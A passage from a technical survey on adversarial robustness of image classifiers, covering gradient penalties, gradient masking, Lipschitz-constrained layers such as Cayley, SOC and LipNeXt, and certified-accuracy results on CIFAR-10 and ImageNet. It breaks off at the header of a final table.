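The weights $s_k$ are the probabilities of the wrong classes, and they add up to $1 - s_y$. It follows that

$$\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_* \le (1 - s_y(x))\, \max_{k \ne y} \|\nabla F_k(x) - \nabla F_y(x)\|_*.$$

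As the margin grows, the predicted probability $s_y$ of the correct class approaches 1, and $1 - s_y$ shrinks exponentially. The loss gradient can therefore vanish even while the score gradients grow.

In an example with two classes and a one-dimensional input, $F_1(x) - F_2(x) = kx$. For every $k > 0$, the decision boundary is at $x = 0$, so an input of class 1 at $x = 1$ is at distance 1 from it, and the Lipschitz certificate is $k/k = 1$. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-kx})$, and the absolute value of its gradient at $x = 1$ is $k/(1 + e^k)$. The last two columns give the increase in loss when an attack moves the input by 1.1, to $x = -0.1$, where the prediction is wrong.

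| $k$ | Gradient of the score difference | Loss gradient | Predicted increase in loss | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0005 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 100 | $3.7 \times 10^{-42}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{-42}$ | 10.0 |

Training can thus make the penalty almost disappear by multiplying the scores by a large factor $k$, without changing any prediction or distance to the boundary. A factor close to zero also shrinks the gradient, but then the loss stays high. Increasing $k$ doesn't reduce the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which grows with $k^2$.

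A small loss gradient does not by itself stop FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign. At $k = 10$, FGSM still moves the input towards the boundary. But at $k = 110$, the gradient is smaller than any positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store, so the computed gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged.

Researchers call this gradient masking. The gradients at data points are too small or misleading to guide an attack, although small perturbations can still change the prediction. Defensive distillation, a defence from 2016, masked gradients through the same kind of scaling. The network trains with its logits divided by a large number (50 in Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments) but makes predictions without the division. On two of their three datasets, the distilled networks' gradients vanished, and FGSM returned the original images. Perturbations designed for other networks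 easily fooled the distilled ones.

Confidence can have the same effect in an ordinary network. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) attacked a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ten gradient steps. The attack failed on only 0.25% of the images. The average 1-norm of the loss gradient was 0.030 on those images and 3,021 on those where it succeeded. But AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, reduced the accuracy to 0.00%, so the small gradients were not a sign of robustness.

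Label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1, penalizes extreme confidence. With a target of 0.9 in the two-class example, the loss gradient is $k\,|s_1 - 0.9|$, which grows with $k$ once the network is overconfident. But this gradient is zero when the predicted probability equals the target, however steep the scores are. A penalty on the gradients of the score differences avoids both problems.

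### What curvature adds

Finlay and Oberman state what else is needed besides a small gradient. Let $m(x)$ be the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the most by which $m$ can fall below its linear approximation within a distance $\varepsilon$ of any input. No perturbation smaller than $\varepsilon$ changes a correct prediction if

$$m(x) \ge \varepsilon\,\|\nabla m(x)\|_* + \omega(\varepsilon).$$

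A small gradient at a data point implies robustness there only if the margin is also large and the linear approximation is accurate. A gradient penalty directly controls only the gradient. Raising the softmax temperature shrinks the gradient, but it also shrinks the margin by the same factor, as does any scaling down of the scores.

For a twice-differentiable score difference $g$, the error of the linear approximation depends on the curvature. If the norm of the matrix of second derivatives is at most $M$ near $x$, then $g$ can fall by at most $b\varepsilon + \frac12 M\varepsilon^2$ within distance $\varepsilon$, where $b = \|\nabla g(x)\|_*$. Setting this equal to $g(x)$ gives the radius

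$$\frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2M g(x)}}{M},$$

provided that the bound on the curvature holds that far out. With $b = 4$ and $M = 2$, it reproduces the radius of 0.646 found earlier for $g(x) = x^2 - 1$ at $x = 2$.

Weng and colleagues used this formula for a second-order CLEVER score, estimating $M$ from samples. On a CIFAR-10 network with smooth activations, this score was higher than the first-order score for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when the target was random. The average scores for random targets were 0.036 and 0.049, while an attack needed a perturbation of 0.264. Neither score is a bound, since both depend on sampled maxima. Finlay and Oberman also estimate $\omega$ by sampling for large networks, so their figures for those networks are not bounds either.

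A reliable radius needs a bound on the curvature of the score difference over the whole neighbourhood, not only at the data point. High confidence makes the curvature of the loss small at the data point, just as it does the gradient. In the two-class example with $k = 10$, the second derivative of the loss is 0.0045 at $x = 1$ but 25 at the boundary.

### Tests on ImageNet

Double backpropagation was too slow for large networks, according to Finlay and Oberman, so they replaced the gradient norm with a finite difference. Their method computes the unit vector $v$ in the direction of the loss gradient, takes a small step of length $h$ along it, and uses

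$$\left(\frac{\ell(x + hv) - \ell(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

as the penalty. This avoids differentiating a gradient. Training on ImageNet took only 50% longer than ordinary training, or 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. They describe the resulting robustness as competitive with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues disagree, writing that no earlier gradient penalty had shown competitive results on ImageNet.

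Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to double backpropagation, penalising the 1-norm of the loss gradient at unperturbed images. They trained a Swin transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers, and compared the results with those of adversarial training using a three-step attack. Both runs started from the same kind of pretrained network. The middle columns show accuracy under AutoAttack at three limits on the change to each pixel.

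| Training | Ordinary accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

The penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at the largest limit, in 63% of the computing time. It still took about 2.5 times as long per batch as ordinary training. A stronger penalty raised accuracy under attack to 52.5% but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

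On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, the penalised network had 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.1% for adversarial training. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was higher, at 77.7% compared with 69.8%.

The activation function made a large difference. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ReLU and with two smooth alternatives, GELU and SiLU. These are the accuracies without an attack and under AutoAttack at 4/255:

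| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% / 6.8% | 59.5% / 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% / 30.0% | 59.3% / 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% / 30.6% | 60.6% / 33.4% |

Reducing the penalty during training requires the derivative of the input gradient with respect to the network's parameters. For a single unit $\text{ReLU}(wx + b)$, the input gradient is $w$ when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. A change in $b$ can switch the unit off, but the derivative of the input gradient with respect to $b$ is zero almost everywhere, so the penalty's gradient doesn't reflect the switch. Smooth activations don't have this problem. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues successfully used ReLU in small CIFAR-10 networks, which suggests that whether training with ReLU fails depends on the size of the network or the strength of the penalty.

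Although a gradient penalty and single-step adversarial training agree to first order, they behaved differently on the transformer. At one point, the network trained on single-step attacks had 52% accuracy against such attacks but 9.8% against a 100-step attack. The penalised network had no such collapse. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) cites an explanation from earlier work that single-step training can reach a solution where the loss is no longer approximately linear, so the single step misses the worst perturbation.

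Full adversarial training did better than the penalty, even though the average Euclidean norm of the loss gradient at the data points was 0.31 for both transformers. The average curvature there was also similar, at 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. But the gradient and the curvature rose faster in the penalised network along the path from an image to its attacked version. Adversarial training lowers the loss at points along such paths, while the penalty acts only at their starting point.

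Robustness depends on more than the size of the gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a transformer to align the gradients of its class scores with the edges in the image, without penalising the gradient norm. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 35.0%.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Gradient penalties remain one of several standard approaches. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) lists them alongside constraints on weights, activations, class margins and architecture. Recent papers mostly look for ways to get a similar effect with less computation.

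Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, use gradient norms to choose training data. They average the norm of each image's loss gradient over all passes through the data and keep only the images with the lowest averages. Networks trained on these images had up to 7% higher accuracy under attack than networks trained on subsets chosen by other methods. Images with low averages were also harder to attack, but the test that showed this used only a gradient-based attack, which gradient masking can weaken. A low average can also result from high confidence or a distant decision boundary.

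In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) put the computation needed to penalise curvature directly at about four times that of ordinary training. They argue that a larger learning rate can reduce the curvature with almost no extra computation. Their experiments test the stability of explanations, which show the pixels that influenced a prediction, so they don't establish that the predictions themselves become more robust.

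Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, avoid input gradients altogether. For a given layer input $z$, they write the ReLU step as

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = (I - vv^\top)z,$$

where $v$ is a unit vector that the program computes from $z$. Multiplying $v$ by the transposed weight matrices of the earlier layers gives a direction in the input space, one for each hidden layer. Training then penalises the network's response to small steps in these directions.

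The method takes about as much computation as 2.8 attack steps. Johnson and Rim tested it only on handwritten digits and make no claim about larger images. It matched adversarial training with 40 attack steps for perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's Euclidean norm, and adversarial training with three steps for perturbations of up to 2%. Above each limit, it did worse than the corresponding adversarial training.

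### Detecting gradient masking

A direct test compares the predicted increase in loss, $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*$, with the increase a strong attack achieves. In the two-class example with $k = 10$, the predicted increase is 0.0005 and the achieved increase is 1.31. A large discrepancy shows that the loss gradient predicts the attack's effect poorly, whether because of confidence or curvature. Running the attack on score differences instead of the cross-entropy loss removes the effect of confidence.

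The other common checks vary the attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied several of them to their penalised transformer at a limit of 4/255.

| Check | Sign of masking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of attack steps | The attack succeeds much more often | Success rose by 0.02 points |
| Add attacks with other objectives | The attack succeeds much more often | Success rose by 0.08 points |
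| Use perturbations designed for another network | They work better than a direct attack | Accuracy was 63.6%, against 54% under a direct attack |
| Allow larger perturbations | Accuracy levels off above zero | Accuracy fell to zero |

AutoAttack also includes an attack that uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. Accuracy under the combined attacks is 51.6%, a little below the 54% under the direct gradient attack, but some drop is normal when attacks are combined. On CIFAR-10, switching from a gradient attack to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 7.1 points for the penalised network and 6.8 for the adversarially trained one, so the penalty doesn't seem to have caused unusual gradient masking.

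*Measuring the False Sense of Security* argues that gradient masking is a matter of degree and proposes measuring it without building a special attack for each defence. Such a measurement could show which networks need closer testing.

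## Networks built to have a known constant

A gradient penalty leaves a network's Lipschitz constant unknown, and upper bounds computed after training are often too large to be useful. The alternative is to restrict training so that it can only produce networks with a small, known constant. Most such networks are chains of layers that are each 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, so the product bound for the whole chain is 1. Dividing the margin by $\sqrt2$ then gives a certified radius after a single run of the network.

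It is easy to make a layer 1-Lipschitz by dividing its weight matrix by the spectral norm, but harder to keep the network's actual slopes close to the limit of 1. If the slopes are much smaller than 1, the margins and certified radii are small too.

### Why layers should preserve the gradient's length

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient of the loss by the transposed Jacobian of each layer in turn. A 1-Lipschitz layer can shorten the gradient but never lengthen it. Li and colleagues call the cumulative effect gradient norm attenuation. If each of 20 layers multiplies the gradient's length by 0.9, 12% of it remains at the input. The scores then change by 0.12 per unit of distance, but the certificate is computed for a change of up to 1, so the certified radius is about an eighth of the distance to the boundary.

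Dividing a matrix by its spectral norm sets its largest singular value to 1, but the matrix can still shrink most vectors. For example, singular values of 3, 1 and 0.5 become 1, 0.33 and 0.17, so the matrix preserves length in only one direction. An orthogonal matrix, a square matrix $W$ with $W^\top W = I$, preserves the length of every vector because all its singular values are 1.

ReLU also shortens the gradient, because backpropagation sets its component at every inactive unit to zero. If half the units are inactive and the gradient is spread evenly over all of them, its length falls by a factor of $\sqrt2$ per layer, or 32 over ten layers. Training can avoid this shrinkage by keeping the units active, but a ReLU that is always active is the identity, and a network of such units is linear. Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse identified this problem in 2019.

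For example, a ReLU network can compute the absolute value as $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, using the weight column $(1,-1)$ and row $(1,1)$, each of norm $\sqrt2$. Scaling both down to norm 1 gives $|x|/2$, whose slope is half of what the constraint allows.

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values in each group. Sorting only reorders the values, so the Jacobian is a permutation matrix and preserves length. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin and maps $(a, b)$ to $(\max(a, b), \min(a, b))$. A MaxMin network whose weight matrices all have norm 1 can compute $|x|$ exactly. The first layer maps $x$ to $(x, -x)/\sqrt2$, MaxMin turns this into $(|x|, -|x|)/\sqrt2$, and the second layer, the row $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, maps that to $|x|$.

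Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks with constrained norms can approximate any function that meets the same Lipschitz limit. Their proof requires that the maximum or minimum of two such networks is another such network, and that for any two inputs and any pair of values the limit permits, some network takes those values at those inputs. Brau and colleagues point out that the proof applies to constraints in the maximum norm and doesn't carry over directly to the Euclidean norm.

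ReLU can recover this expressive power if the network has skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Consider the layer

$$x - \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\, W^\top\, \text{ReLU}(Wx + b).$$

The layer $x - 2W^\top \text{ReLU}(Wx + b)/\|W\|_2^2$ has Jacobian $I - 2W^\top D W/\|W\|_2^2$, where $D$ is diagonal, with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of $W^\top D W$ lie between 0 and $\|W\|_2^2$, so those of the Jacobian lie between $-1$ and 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz. In one dimension, with $W = 1$ and $b = 0$, the layer computes $x - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) = -|x|$, which has slope 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at 0. Where the ReLU is inactive, the skip connection passes the input through unchanged.

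In 2025, Davide Murari, Takashi Furuya and Carola-Bibiane Schönlieb proved that 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU networks can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has proved such a result for functions with several outputs, such as the scores of a multi-class classifier.

### In the loss: Parseval networks

Moustapha Cisse and colleagues introduced Parseval networks in 2017. They add a penalty for each weight matrix to the training loss:

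$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2.$$

The penalty is zero when $W^\top W = I$. With $\beta = 1/2$ and a step size of $1/2$, one gradient step on the penalty alone replaces each singular value $s$ by $s(3 - s^2)/2$. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Repeating this step is a standard algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix, which Åke Björck and Clazett Bowie published in 1971.

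Minimizing the orthogonality penalty to convergence after every weight update would take too long, so Parseval networks take only a few steps, while the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality. The penalty cannot fully counteract this, because its gradient is zero at an orthogonal matrix. For example, if a layer has a single weight $w$, the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 1 and the classification loss has slope $-0.1$, the two gradients cancel at $w = 1.024$ instead of 1. Twenty such layers have a product bound of 1.6, so a certificate that assumed a constant of 1 would overstate the guaranteed radius by 60%. The layers' norms therefore have to be computed after training.

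### In the parameters: spectral normalisation and orthogonal maps

A parameterisation enforces the Lipschitz constraint exactly. The optimiser updates a free matrix $\theta$, and the layer uses $W = \Phi(\theta)$, where $\Phi$ maps any $\theta$ to the weights of a 1-Lipschitz layer. Spectral normalisation, which Takeru Miyato and colleagues published in 2018, uses $\Phi(\theta) = \theta/\|\theta\|_2$. It usually estimates the norm by power iteration, which can underestimate it, and it lets the smaller singular values shrink.

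The Cayley transform gives an orthogonal matrix instead. Start from any square matrix, for example

$$\theta = \begin{bmatrix} 7 & 2 \\ 1.5 & -3 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A = \theta - \theta^\top = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix $A$ is skew-symmetric, meaning that $A^\top = -A$. The transform is

$$Q = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \cdot \frac{1}{1.25}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{bmatrix}.$$

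The columns of $Q$ have length 1 and are perpendicular, so $Q$ is a rotation, here by 53 degrees. $Q$ is orthogonal for every $\theta$, because $(I - A)^\top = I + A$ and the factors $I - A$ and $I + A$ commute. If the off-diagonal entry of $A$ is $a$, the angle is $2\arctan a$. The transform can therefore produce every rotation of the plane except a half turn, which it approaches as $a$ grows, but no reflections. The diagonal entries of $\theta$ have no effect on $Q$.

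In 2021, Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter applied the Cayley transform to convolutional layers, using it on the small matrix at each frequency of the Fourier transform. This requires inverting a matrix for every frequency in every layer at each training step.

Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) uses the matrix exponential $I + A + A^2/2 + A^3/6 + \dots$, which is also orthogonal when $A$ is skew-symmetric. Each further term takes one more convolution, so SOC truncates the series to five terms during training and twelve afterwards. If all the singular values of $A$ are 1, the five-term sum multiplies lengths by 0.994, while the twelve-term sum is accurate to about a billionth.

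Li and colleagues' BCOP method builds orthogonal convolutions from small pieces, each covering two neighbouring positions in the image. A piece projects the vector of channel values at one position onto a subspace, projects the vector at the next position onto the perpendicular subspace, and adds the two results. Every component of the input ends up in exactly one output position, so the output has the same norm as the input. Chaining pieces gives larger filters.

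Li and colleagues also found that the set of orthogonal convolutions falls into separate parts, which hinders training because gradient descent cannot move between them. For a one-dimensional filter with three positions and 64 channels, there are 258 parts. They prove that with twice as many channels, a single part can represent all the convolutions that their construction gives with the original number, but this requires four times as many parameters.

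### How the layers compare

Published results for these layers are hard to compare because the networks differ in size and training time. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues tested seven kinds of layer with the same architecture, loss function and MaxMin activation, and trained each network for 24 hours on one graphics card. They tried up to four network sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. The table gives the highest certified accuracy across these sizes at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

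| Layer | Construction | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | Exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution | 66.3% | 21.2% | Several convolutions per layer, also after training |
| CPL | The residual ReLU layer above | 65.2% | 20.3% | Two convolutions per layer |
| LOT | $\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1/2}$ at each frequency | 64.6% | 21.9% | Slow training, very high memory use |
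| SLL | CPL with the rescaling from AOL | 62.8% | 18.8% | Two convolutions per layer |
| AOL | Rescales the columns of $\theta$ | 61.5% | 21.0% | Little, and none after training |
| BCOP | Chains small orthogonal filters | 61.5% | 17.2% | Slow training, none afterwards |
| Cayley | Cayley transform at each frequency | 61.1% | 19.5% | Slow training |

AOL multiplies column $i$ of $\theta$ by $\big(\sum_j |\theta^\top\theta|_{ij}\big)^{-1/2}$. For the matrix with rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$, both factors are $1/\sqrt{45}$, and the singular values become 1 and $1/3$. The rescaled matrix is orthogonal only if the columns of $\theta$ are already perpendicular.

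Prach and colleagues recommend CPL as the best compromise, SOC where computing time matters less, and AOL or BCOP where the finished network has to be fast. They attribute the good results of CPL and SOC to skip connections or their equivalent, although SLL also has a skip connection and did worse than LOT.

AOL, CPL and SLL layers aren't guaranteed to preserve the gradient's norm, but the experiments showed no sign of vanishing gradients. This is probably because training makes these layers nearly orthogonal on its own, as *LipNeXt* reports. Whether a layer is exactly orthogonal therefore matters less than whether it can become nearly orthogonal during training.

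### In the optimiser: LipNeXt

A parameterisation has to compute $\Phi$ and its derivative at every training step. The optimiser can instead start from orthogonal weights and take only steps that keep them orthogonal. Each step has two parts. The optimiser removes the component of the gradient $G$ that would stretch the matrix, which leaves

$$g = G - \tfrac12 W(W^\top G + G^\top W).$$

It then replaces $W$ by $W\exp(-\alpha W^\top g)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. The exponent is skew-symmetric, so the exponential and the new $W$ are both orthogonal.

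For example, let $W = I$ and let $G$ have rows $(1,2)$ and $(0,1)$. Then $g$ has rows $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$. An ordinary step $W - 0.1g$ has rows $(1,-0.1)$ and $(0.1,1)$ and multiplies every length by 1.005. 1,000 such errors would multiply lengths by about 145. The exponential instead gives an exact rotation by 0.1 radians.

Computing a matrix exponential is slow for large matrices. Large networks train with small steps, which keep the exponent $A$ close to zero, so *LipNeXt* approximates the exponential by $I + A + A^2/2$ when the Frobenius norm of $A$ is below 0.05. For a two-dimensional rotation, this changes lengths by at most two parts in ten million. *LipNeXt* uses more terms for larger updates and the full exponential for very large ones. Once per pass through the data, it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this replacement, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10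 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

Brau and colleagues know of no comparable optimiser for convolution filters, so LipNeXt uses no convolutions. Each block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix $R$, shifts some of the resulting channels by one pixel and multiplies by $R^\top$. After another orthogonal matrix, the activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. All these operations preserve the gradient's length. Shifting a quarter of the channels worked best. With no shifts, the network can't combine neighbouring pixels, and certified accuracy fell to 53.6%. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%.

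*LipNeXt* justifies the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or $-1$. This is not true in general, because the filter $(2/3, 2/3, -1/3)$ preserves all distances on a ring of three pixels. The theorem holds for a filter of width $k$ when the image is at least $2k - 1$ pixels wide and high, which covers the usual 3-by-3 filters.

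### Losses that enlarge the certified radius

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have tiny margins, and one with constant scores has none at all. To certify a correct prediction at radius $\varepsilon$, the margin must exceed $\sqrt2 L\varepsilon$. The simplest loss that aims for this is the hinge loss

$$\max(0,\; \sqrt2 L\varepsilon - \text{margin}),$$

which is zero for every image with a large enough margin.

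The usual cross-entropy loss works badly when the Lipschitz constant is 1. With two classes and a margin of 0.34, as for the image that the 1-Lipschitz network certified to a distance of 0.24, the predicted probability of the correct class is only 0.58. The image therefore has a weight of $1 - 0.58 = 0.42$ in the loss gradient, compared with 0.5 for an image exactly on the boundary. As a result, training gives almost as much weight to images that are already safe as to those that it could still get right.

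Dividing the scores by a temperature $t$ before the softmax changes how much weight each image gets. With $t = 0.05$, the weight of the image with margin 0.34 drops to 0.001, while an image on the boundary still has a weight of 0.5. A low temperature therefore favours accuracy, while a high one keeps increasing margins that are already large, which helps robustness at large radii.

Yusuke Tsuzuku, Issei Sato and Masashi Sugiyama introduced Lipschitz-margin training in 2018, which builds the target radius into the cross-entropy loss. It lowers the correct class's score relative to the others by an offset $\xi = \sqrt2 L\varepsilon$, so the network must win by more than this amount to get a low loss. Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert later added the temperature:

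$$t \cdot \text{cross-entropy}\!\left(\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{F(x) - \xi e_y}{t}\right),\, y\right),$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. For two classes, this becomes the hinge loss as $t$ approaches zero.

GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, adds a class that means "not certified". As Brau and colleagues present it, the extra class's score is the second highest score plus $\sqrt2 L\varepsilon$. If the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.5, $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the extra class scores 1.85, which is below 2.0, so the prediction is certified. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it scores 2.21, which is the highest score, so the prediction is not certified. Training with ordinary cross-entropy on all the outputs penalises correct predictions that lack a certificate.

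GloRo doesn't need 1-Lipschitz layers, because it recomputes the product bound during training. Scaling up the scores doesn't help the network either, since $L$ grows by the same factor. (The published code had errors that could make its certificates false.)

Later losses are more selective. EMMA, which is used to train LipNeXt, encourages a large radius only against the current runner-up class. The loss for BRONet, a 2025 network, gives less weight to images whose margins are already comfortably above the target.

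In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) directly reward a larger certified radius for each correctly classified image. The pairwise radius is a minimum over rival classes, so it depends on only one of them at a time. They replace it with a smooth lower bound that depends on all of them.

This loss needs a bound that is tight but quick to recompute. Fazlyab and colleagues use the identity $\text{ReLU}(v) = v/2 + |v|/2$. For a network with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and one layer of ReLUs between them, it gives

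$$L \le \tfrac12\|W_2W_1\|_2 + \tfrac12\|W_2\|_2\|W_1\|_2,$$

which never exceeds the product bound. For the earlier network whose two layers triple different coordinates, the result is 6. The product bound is 9 and the true constant 3.

### Choosing the scale by calibration

Dividing a 1-Lipschitz network's scores by $t$ in the loss has the same effect as training a network with constant $1/t$. The certified radii of a finished network don't depend on this scale, but the scale used in training affects which function the network learns. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the scale by calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct.

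LiST sets aside a tenth of the training images. After each pass through the rest, it finds the temperature $T$ that would best calibrate the network on the images set aside, and replaces the constant $L$ with $L/T$. An overconfident network has $T > 1$, so its constant shrinks. Training then continues on all the images with the final constant. On CIFAR-10, runs that started with constants between 0.01 and 10 all reached final constants of about 35, within 3% of each other.

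These results are for CIFAR-10 networks based on ResNet-18. Certified accuracy is measured at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, and the attack uses a Euclidean radius of 0.5.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L = 1$ | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| $L = 4$ | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| $L = 32$ | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| $L = 128$ | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
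| LiST, no offset | 86.6% | 34.5% | 43.3% |
| LiST, offset $\xi = 3$ | 76.9% | 63.1% | 53.0% |

Calibration alone does not lead to high certified accuracy. LiST without an offset certified 34.5% of the images, far fewer than the network with $L = 4$, and only 25.8% in another experiment in the same paper. Adding an offset raised the figure to 63.1% with little loss of calibration. The practical benefit is that a user has to choose only the offset, not the constant as well.

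At $L = 128$, the certificates cover less than 1% of the images, although almost a third withstand an attack at more than three times the radius. The product bound is evidently very loose for that network.

### Training against the plain product bound

Specialised layers exist because the product bound is usually loose for networks trained without regard to it. A network trained to make the bound small may behave differently. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*.

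Kuang and colleagues start from linear layers, where rebalancing the weights between layers can change the product bound without changing the function. They prove that for any chain of square matrices whose product is the identity, the product of the norms is 1 exactly when each matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal one. A penalty on the product bound can therefore close the gap between the bound and the true Lipschitz constant without changing what the network computes. Real networks are nonlinear, but they have many more parameters than necessary, which leaves room for the same kind of adjustment.

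They also replaced ReLU with an activation that turns each number $v$ into the pair $(\cos v, \sin v)$. Its derivative, $(-\sin v, \cos v)$, has length 1 everywhere, so the activation never shortens the gradient. The activation also makes biases unnecessary. The sum $\sin(v) + \sin(v + \pi)$ is always zero, but the product bound for a network that computes this sum is positive, because the bound doesn't take the bias $\pi$ into account. The same function written as $a\cos v + b\sin v$ has $a = b = 0$, so its bound is zero.

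Training minimises the loss plus $\mu$ times the product bound, and periodically multiplies $\mu$ by the ratio of the current bound to the target. For instance, if the bound is twice the target, $\mu$ doubles.

On MNIST, Kuang and colleagues compared their method with AOL, CPL, SLL and the related Sandwich layer at ten target Lipschitz constants from 10 to 100. Their method had the lowest training loss at the seven largest targets, and CPL had the lowest at the other three. Ordinary ReLU networks trained against the product bound also had lower loss than all four specialised layers at targets of about 60 and above, but at a target of 10 the ReLU networks' loss was over ten times that of CPL. The activation therefore matters more when the limit is strict.

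These differences matter little in practice for classification. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every target, and Kuang and colleagues did not report certified accuracy. The benefit was larger in a second experiment, where they trained networks to compress and reconstruct digits. Each network had a constant of at most 1, measured in a norm that it learned. With the new activation, the reconstruction error was 12% to 24% lower than with principal component analysis, the standard linear method. Other 1-Lipschitz networks, including those with MaxMin, at best matched principal component analysis.

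Results on certified accuracy point the same way. *LipNeXt* reproduces a CIFAR-10 comparison of seven ways to control the constant, all using the same kind of training with extra generated images. A penalty on the product bound, with norms computed by power iteration, reached 78.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. The other six methods, all specialised layers, ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%.

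### Results since 2021

The next table lists networks trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images. A perturbation of size 36/255 is small. It can change one colour value by 36 of its 255 levels, or every value in the image by about two thirds of a level.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
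| LOT (2022) | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 36.3% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| SLL (2023) | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

Certified accuracy at the smaller radius rose by almost 12 points in five years. At the larger radius, the 2022 AOL network still has the highest certified accuracy in the table, with low ordinary accuracy as the trade-off.

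Better layers explain only a small part of the progress. In the comparison with generated images, a network with 68 million parameters and Cayley layers reached 77.7%, compared with 61.4% for the original Cayley network. Both networks used the same method to make their layers orthogonal, but they differed in size, loss, training data and the rest of the architecture.

Much of this comes from adding images generated by diffusion models, which learn to produce new images resembling a dataset. These images raised the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2%. A 512-million-parameter version reached 81.7%, with 92.7% ordinary accuracy. *LipNeXt* attributes the 256-million-parameter network's lower figure at 108/255 in the table to overfitting on a small dataset.

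In 2025, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% certified accuracy, according to Brau and colleagues. At that rate, a gain of 20% would take 16 times as much data.

ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and larger photographs, is much harder. *LipNeXt* trained separate networks for a radius of 36/255 and a radius of 1.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 1 |
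|---|---|---|---|---|
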